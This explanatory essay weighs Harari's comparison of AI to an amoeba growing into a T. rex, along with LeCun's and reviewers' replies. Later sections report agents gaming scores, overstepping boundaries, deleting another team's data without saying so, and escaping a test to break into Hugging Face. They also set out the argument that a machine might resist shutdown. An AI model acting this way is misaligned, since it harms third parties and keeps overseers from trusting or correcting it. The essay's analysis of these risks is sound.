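Harari supported his worry about time to adapt with a historical precedent, which Taylor quotes. He said that after the Industrial Revolution it took "a century, a century and a half" of failed experiments to "somehow get it right", and he counted imperialism, communism and Nazism among those experiments.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. A model might discover a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

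Figures from American workplaces mostly support them. Census Bureau data in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 16% of employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026, while 47% used it less than a few times a year or never. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. None of these figures changed nearly as fast as AI's score on freelance projects, which rose sixteenfold in about a year.

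Slow adoption gives people time to adjust only if AI's effects depend on widespread adoption. Many do. An accounting firm that hasn't bought an AI system has not yet had to reorganise around one. But a single user can do harm with a powerful model before most firms have adopted it. The slowness that delays AI's benefits can also delay new laws and safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They think institutions need serious reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They and Harari agree that people change slowly, but disagree about how much of AI's impact can arrive before people adapt.

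People can also slow AI down. Harari told the CogX audience that developing a technology doesn't oblige anyone to deploy it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on development itself. AI companies would agree on levels of loss and other measures, and would not pass each level until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss alone would make a poor limit, because companies could stay within it and get their gains from reinforcement learning instead. If companies did adopt such limits, the timing of an AI *T. rex* would depend partly on their decisions about when to proceed, which have no counterpart in the biological evolution Harari uses as a comparison.

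## Does the T. rex image show that future AI will be dangerous?

No, the *T. rex* image only illustrates a large increase in power, and an AI could be powerful without harming anyone. Harari's reasons for thinking AI is dangerous concern language, institutions and human error, and they don't depend on the comparison.

### Power, strangeness and hostility

The image can suggest that future AI will be far stronger than today's, that it will be strange, or that it will behave like a predator. Harari argues for the first two, but he says very little to support the third, and some of his remarks count against it.

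Harari also makes the amoeba comparison in the Noema interview where he likens people to the cells of a body. Before the 2024 American election, he said AI was "at its amoeba stage, basically" and might need just 20 years to reach the dinosaur stage, so people were likely to meet "AI T. rexes in 2040 or 2050".

The dinosaur in that interview stands for greater power. Harari says that social media companies set their algorithms to increase engagement, and the algorithms spread hate, fear and greed because these kept people on the site, though nobody had asked for hatred. If such primitive AI could do so much damage to American democracy, he says, imagine what more advanced AI will do in 10 or 20 years, let alone "when amoebas become dinosaurs".

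Harari uses a different word, "alien", to argue that AI is strange. He means that it makes decisions and processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans, and that it isn't organic. A *T. rex* conveys this strangeness poorly because it is probably the most familiar extinct animal. The unnamed "AI dinosaurs" in his New York talk fit better, since his point there was that nobody knew what they would look like.

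The image of a *T. rex* that destroys humanity comes from a podcast blurb. At CogX in 2023, Harari asked the audience to imagine that an alien species would arrive in five years. Taylor quotes him as saying that the aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, but "they will take our power to control the world". In May of that year, in a debate for the French magazine *Le Point*, he also said that AI might far surpass human intelligence without feeling any emotion. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and isn't happy when it wins, and an AI like that couldn't hate anybody.

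### Where Harari thinks the danger lies

Harari told Noema that a big robot rebellion was "nowhere in sight". He worries instead that people are putting AI into systems that already run the world, where it can gain power without building an army.

Harari compares AI to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who is weaker than any lion on the savannah but "more powerful than all the lions in the world put together" inside the American legal system, because he or she knows how to use it. He expects billions of "AI bureaucrats" to hold similar positions, deciding who gets a loan, a job or a university place, and whom an army should target. He doubts that a company could switch them off if something went wrong, because nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armed forces at once.

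This is why he insists that AI is an agent. A printing press doesn't choose which books to print, whereas an AI could. (In 2023 he was still calling AI the first *tool* that could make decisions by itself. By the Noema interview he had dropped the word.)

Language gives AI another route to power. In a March 2023 essay, Harari and his co-writers argued that AI's mastery of language would let it "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization" (Fortune, 2023), meaning the stories, laws and policies that hold societies together. In an article the next month, excerpted by Econlib, he imagined AI producing fake news for the 2024 presidential race and scriptures for new cults.

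He described a subtler version in his *Le Point* debate, published in full as *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023). Someone comes to trust an AI assistant because it serves them well 95% of the time, but occasionally it nudges their politics in a direction chosen by the people who built it. The danger here comes from those people and doesn't require the AI to have aims of its own.

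Harari thinks dictators are vulnerable too. Many Roman emperors fell to powerful subordinates and none to a democratic revolution, and he sees the same risk for a ruler who takes on a very capable AI as a subordinate. Because one person holds the power in a dictatorship, an AI could control the country by controlling that person. He told Noema that learning to manipulate a paranoid autocrat would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI.

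*AI futures* (2026) similarly describes him as thinking that AI is more likely to do great harm by manipulating people than by taking over nuclear weapons.

### Is a predator the wrong animal?

For the most part, the *T. rex* image does show that future AI will be dangerous. Harari complains in the same interview that *The Terminator* has made people complacent, because they see nothing like the film around them and decide that everything is fine. His *T. rex* could have the same effect, since someone watching for a monster might easily overlook a program that scores loan applications.

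The lawyer example also weakens the *T. rex* comparison. A *T. rex*'s physical strength would be very useful on the savannah but of little use in court. If Harari is right that AI will get its power from its position inside human institutions, a physically powerful predator is the wrong image for it.

Harari's book *Nexus* has a better image of how AI could be dangerous. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, one of the book's guiding metaphors is Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom keeps fetching water, the apprentice can't stop it, and the house floods. Harari's moral is "never summon powers you cannot control". The broom has no malice and does what the apprentice asked, much as the social media algorithms did what they were asked.

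Still, the *T. rex* image has a decent defence, because predators aren't malicious either. A *T. rex* endangered anything nearby because it was huge, hungry and impossible to reason with, not because it hated the animals it ate. If the point is that AI could do terrible harm without any ill will, a large carnivore is a better illustration than a vengeful film robot. Harari could add that an image first has to get people's attention. He credits Hollywood with doing that, even though he thinks it got the story wrong.

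The T. rex image gives a fair idea of how large the harm from future AI could be, but it is misleading about how that harm would happen. A predator hunts even if it has no malice, while a program that turns down loans can harm people without hunting them.

### The case for acting early

The amoeba part of the comparison matters more for regulation than the T. rex part. If AI is weak now but won't stay weak, people should make rules while they still can. Taylor reported that Harari proposed three practical steps at CogX in 2023: bots should have no freedom of speech, AI should not pose as human, and governments should tax major investments in AI to fund regulation and institutions that can keep the technology under control. Harari also distinguished between developing a technology and deploying it.

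These measures make much more sense against persuasive software, which can pass for a person, than against a *T. rex*. A disclosure rule would let a voter know that a bot had written a political message, and she might then discount it. The tax would help regulators hire people who understand what the companies are building.

However, acting early has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is also when people know least about the harm it will do. This is especially serious for Harari, because he says nobody can know what the AI dinosaurs will look like. A rule that bots must identify themselves largely avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on what AI turns into, but detailed rules for today's chatbots might be out of date within a year.

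Harari seems to know this. He told Noema that people who think they can "just" add safety mechanisms and regulations have misunderstood what an agent is, because an agent learns and changes by itself. That is in tension with his own list of rules. The most likely way to reconcile the two is his proposal in *Nexus* for institutions that can respond to problems nobody foresaw, which fixed rules can't do. Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) describes these institutions as combining human and computer abilities to check that new algorithms are safe and fair.

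By October 2026 Harari was also asking for restraint in what companies build. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that, speaking in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, he urged people not to race to superintelligence. He also said that AI could do a lot of good in medicine and transport and that he wasn't calling for a halt to its development. His request goes further than his 2023 distinction between development and deployment, because a company that followed it would leave some systems unbuilt.

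### LeCun's reply to the warnings

Harari debated Yann LeCun in *Le Point*. LeCun then led AI research at Meta and had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He was answering Harari's general warnings about AI rather than the amoeba comparison, which doesn't come up in the debate. Harari mentions single-celled organisms there only as an example of intelligence without consciousness.

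LeCun expected machines to become at least as intelligent as humans, but he thought they "will serve us and have no desire to dominate humanity". He said he had always tried to work with people smarter than himself as a manager and professor. In his view, anyone with a staff of intelligent machines should feel empowered rather than threatened, just as drivers don't feel threatened by cars that are stronger than they are. He called it "ridiculous" to think that a superintelligent system would take over the world the minute someone turned it on.

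He is right that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things, since many very clever people have no interest in being in charge. This is a good objection to reading the *T. rex* as a predator, but Harari could accept it, because he doesn't expect AI to want anything in the way people do.

But an AI might resist control without any wish to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. LeCun himself said in the debate that machines able to plan would have something like emotions, because fear is largely the anticipation of a bad outcome. Such a machine could see being switched off as a bad outcome for its goal. Whether it does will depend on what goals developers manage to give it, and LeCun was confident that future systems would be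 easier to steer.

LeCun also argued that people can correct harm as it appears. When Harari brought up Facebook's algorithms, LeCun said the description had been accurate around 2015 but no longer was. "When you deploy something, you measure the effect", he said, and if the effect is bad, you fix it. He said Facebook had completely changed how it ranked posts and now used AI to find and remove hate speech.

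Harari had given his answer earlier in the debate, when LeCun compared AI to a knife that can be used to cook or to kill. Harari said that a knife doesn't decide what to do, and that with AI people could make a mistake so large that "we may not have time to learn from it". He cited the failed experiments of the industrial age, as he later did at CogX, and argued that humanity survived them only because the technology of the time wasn't powerful enough to destroy it. LeCun replied that people could say the same of every technological revolution, and that the printing press brought religious conflict but also the Enlightenment. Harari responded that the printing press could never have destroyed humanity.

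LeCun's method works well for harm that people can see, survive and reverse. Some harm can't be reversed, even when it is far from apocalyptic. As Harari pointed out, Facebook could change its algorithm, but it couldn't undo a president's election. Historical precedent is weak evidence for either man's view of the largest mistakes. Humanity has survived every past technology, but anyone looking back would see a record of survival even if survival had been unlikely.

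Despite their quarrel, Harari and LeCun were fairly close on what to do. LeCun opposed a pause in research but wanted companies to deploy large AI systems slowly and under public scrutiny, which is nearly what Harari meant by separating development from deployment.

### Objections from reviewers

Reviewers of *Nexus* have criticised Harari's wider warnings, and some of their objections also apply to the *T. rex* comparison. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* argues that he is careless about the past, including the fall of the Roman Republic, and that readers therefore can't trust him on the future. That doesn't follow, because a historian who makes mistakes about Rome can still be right about AI.

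A better criticism in the same review is that he "stacks the deck in favor of AI and against human agency". The *T. rex* image does this too, because it gives people no role except perhaps as prey, whereas every AI system so far exists because people decided to build it. Harari's proposals assume that people can still choose, so the image leaves out part of his own argument.

Australian Book Review criticizes *Nexus* for leaving out technical progress in understanding AI and new proposals for guardrails. This may be the most useful of the three criticisms. The comparison of an amoeba to a *T. rex* describes AI becoming more powerful, but not people becoming better at inspecting and controlling it. If that ability grew just as fast, a much more powerful system need not be more dangerous. Harari can doubt that it will, but the comparison doesn't support that doubt.

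In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, a review of the book for *The Atlantic*, the historian Daniel Immerwahr (2024) wrote that Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points". That is a fair description of the *T. rex* line, which covers four billion years in one sentence. The review ran under a subtitle asking whether such an alarming warning helps people avoid the danger. A person who accepts that a *T. rex* is coming learns that the matter is urgent, but not whether to tax AI, label it or stop developing it.

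### Strong models that rarely cheat

Tests from December 2026 did not show a pattern of the strongest AI models behaving worst, which is evidence that danger doesn't simply grow with power. The security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured how often they cheated. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted something another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

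OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line of models built to be fast and cheap, cheated in 62.8%. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in separate work that cheating depended heavily on training techniques and "not just raw capability".

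These results are evidence against the idea that more powerful AI must behave worse. They are weaker evidence that powerful AI is safe, because cutting corners on a chore is very different from seizing control of a bank, and a capable model may behave better because it recognises a test. How much harm a model causes also depends on what it can do when it misbehaves, even if that is rare.

AI's ability to attack computer networks has grown quickly. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this part of a "rapid advance" since April. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public shouldn't get the same performance. The model that cheated least in one set of tests was also among the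 most capable attackers in another.

An incident in July 2026 shows how the two can combine. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This looks much more like the sorcerer's broom than a *T. rex*, because the agents committed a real break-in while pursuing a mundane goal.

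### Tiger cubs and chickens

In a 2025 interview with CBS News, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, compared humanity to someone raising a cute tiger cub. That person should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. Like Harari's amoeba, the cub is harmless now but won't stay that way. But Hinton's comparison is explicitly about what the grown animal will want, so LeCun's objection applies to it directly. It also includes an owner, who has to decide whether to keep the cub.

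In London in October 2026, Harari told Ressa that there was no known case, in history or evolution, of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said, according to The Nerve, and he expected the gap between humans and AI to be at least as big as the one between chickens and humans. Chickens are dinosaurs, descended from relatives of *T. rex*, but here they stand for humans, whereas the *T. rex* in his 2023 comparison stood for AI.

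The treatment of chickens is a better comparison for Harari's argument than the T. rex. People don't hate chickens, but they keep billions of them in sheds for eggs and meat, with little regard for what the chickens would prefer. Harari fears roughly the same thing from AI, a loss of control to something that doesn't have to be hostile.

His general rule is too strong, however. Hinton has pointed out that a baby controls its mother to a considerable extent, because evolution has made her care about it. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* can make infected rats less afraid of cats, which helps it get into cats, where it reproduces. Harari himself describes physicists taking orders from politicians and clerics who couldn't build a nuclear bomb. His example shows that experts aren't always in charge, though the gap in intelligence there is small or nonexistent.

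None of these cases is very reassuring, since the baby depends on its mother's instincts and the parasite on an adaptation that took many generations to evolve. A larger difference is that developers design AI, whereas chickens had no part in designing humans. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that how developers train AI matters a great deal.
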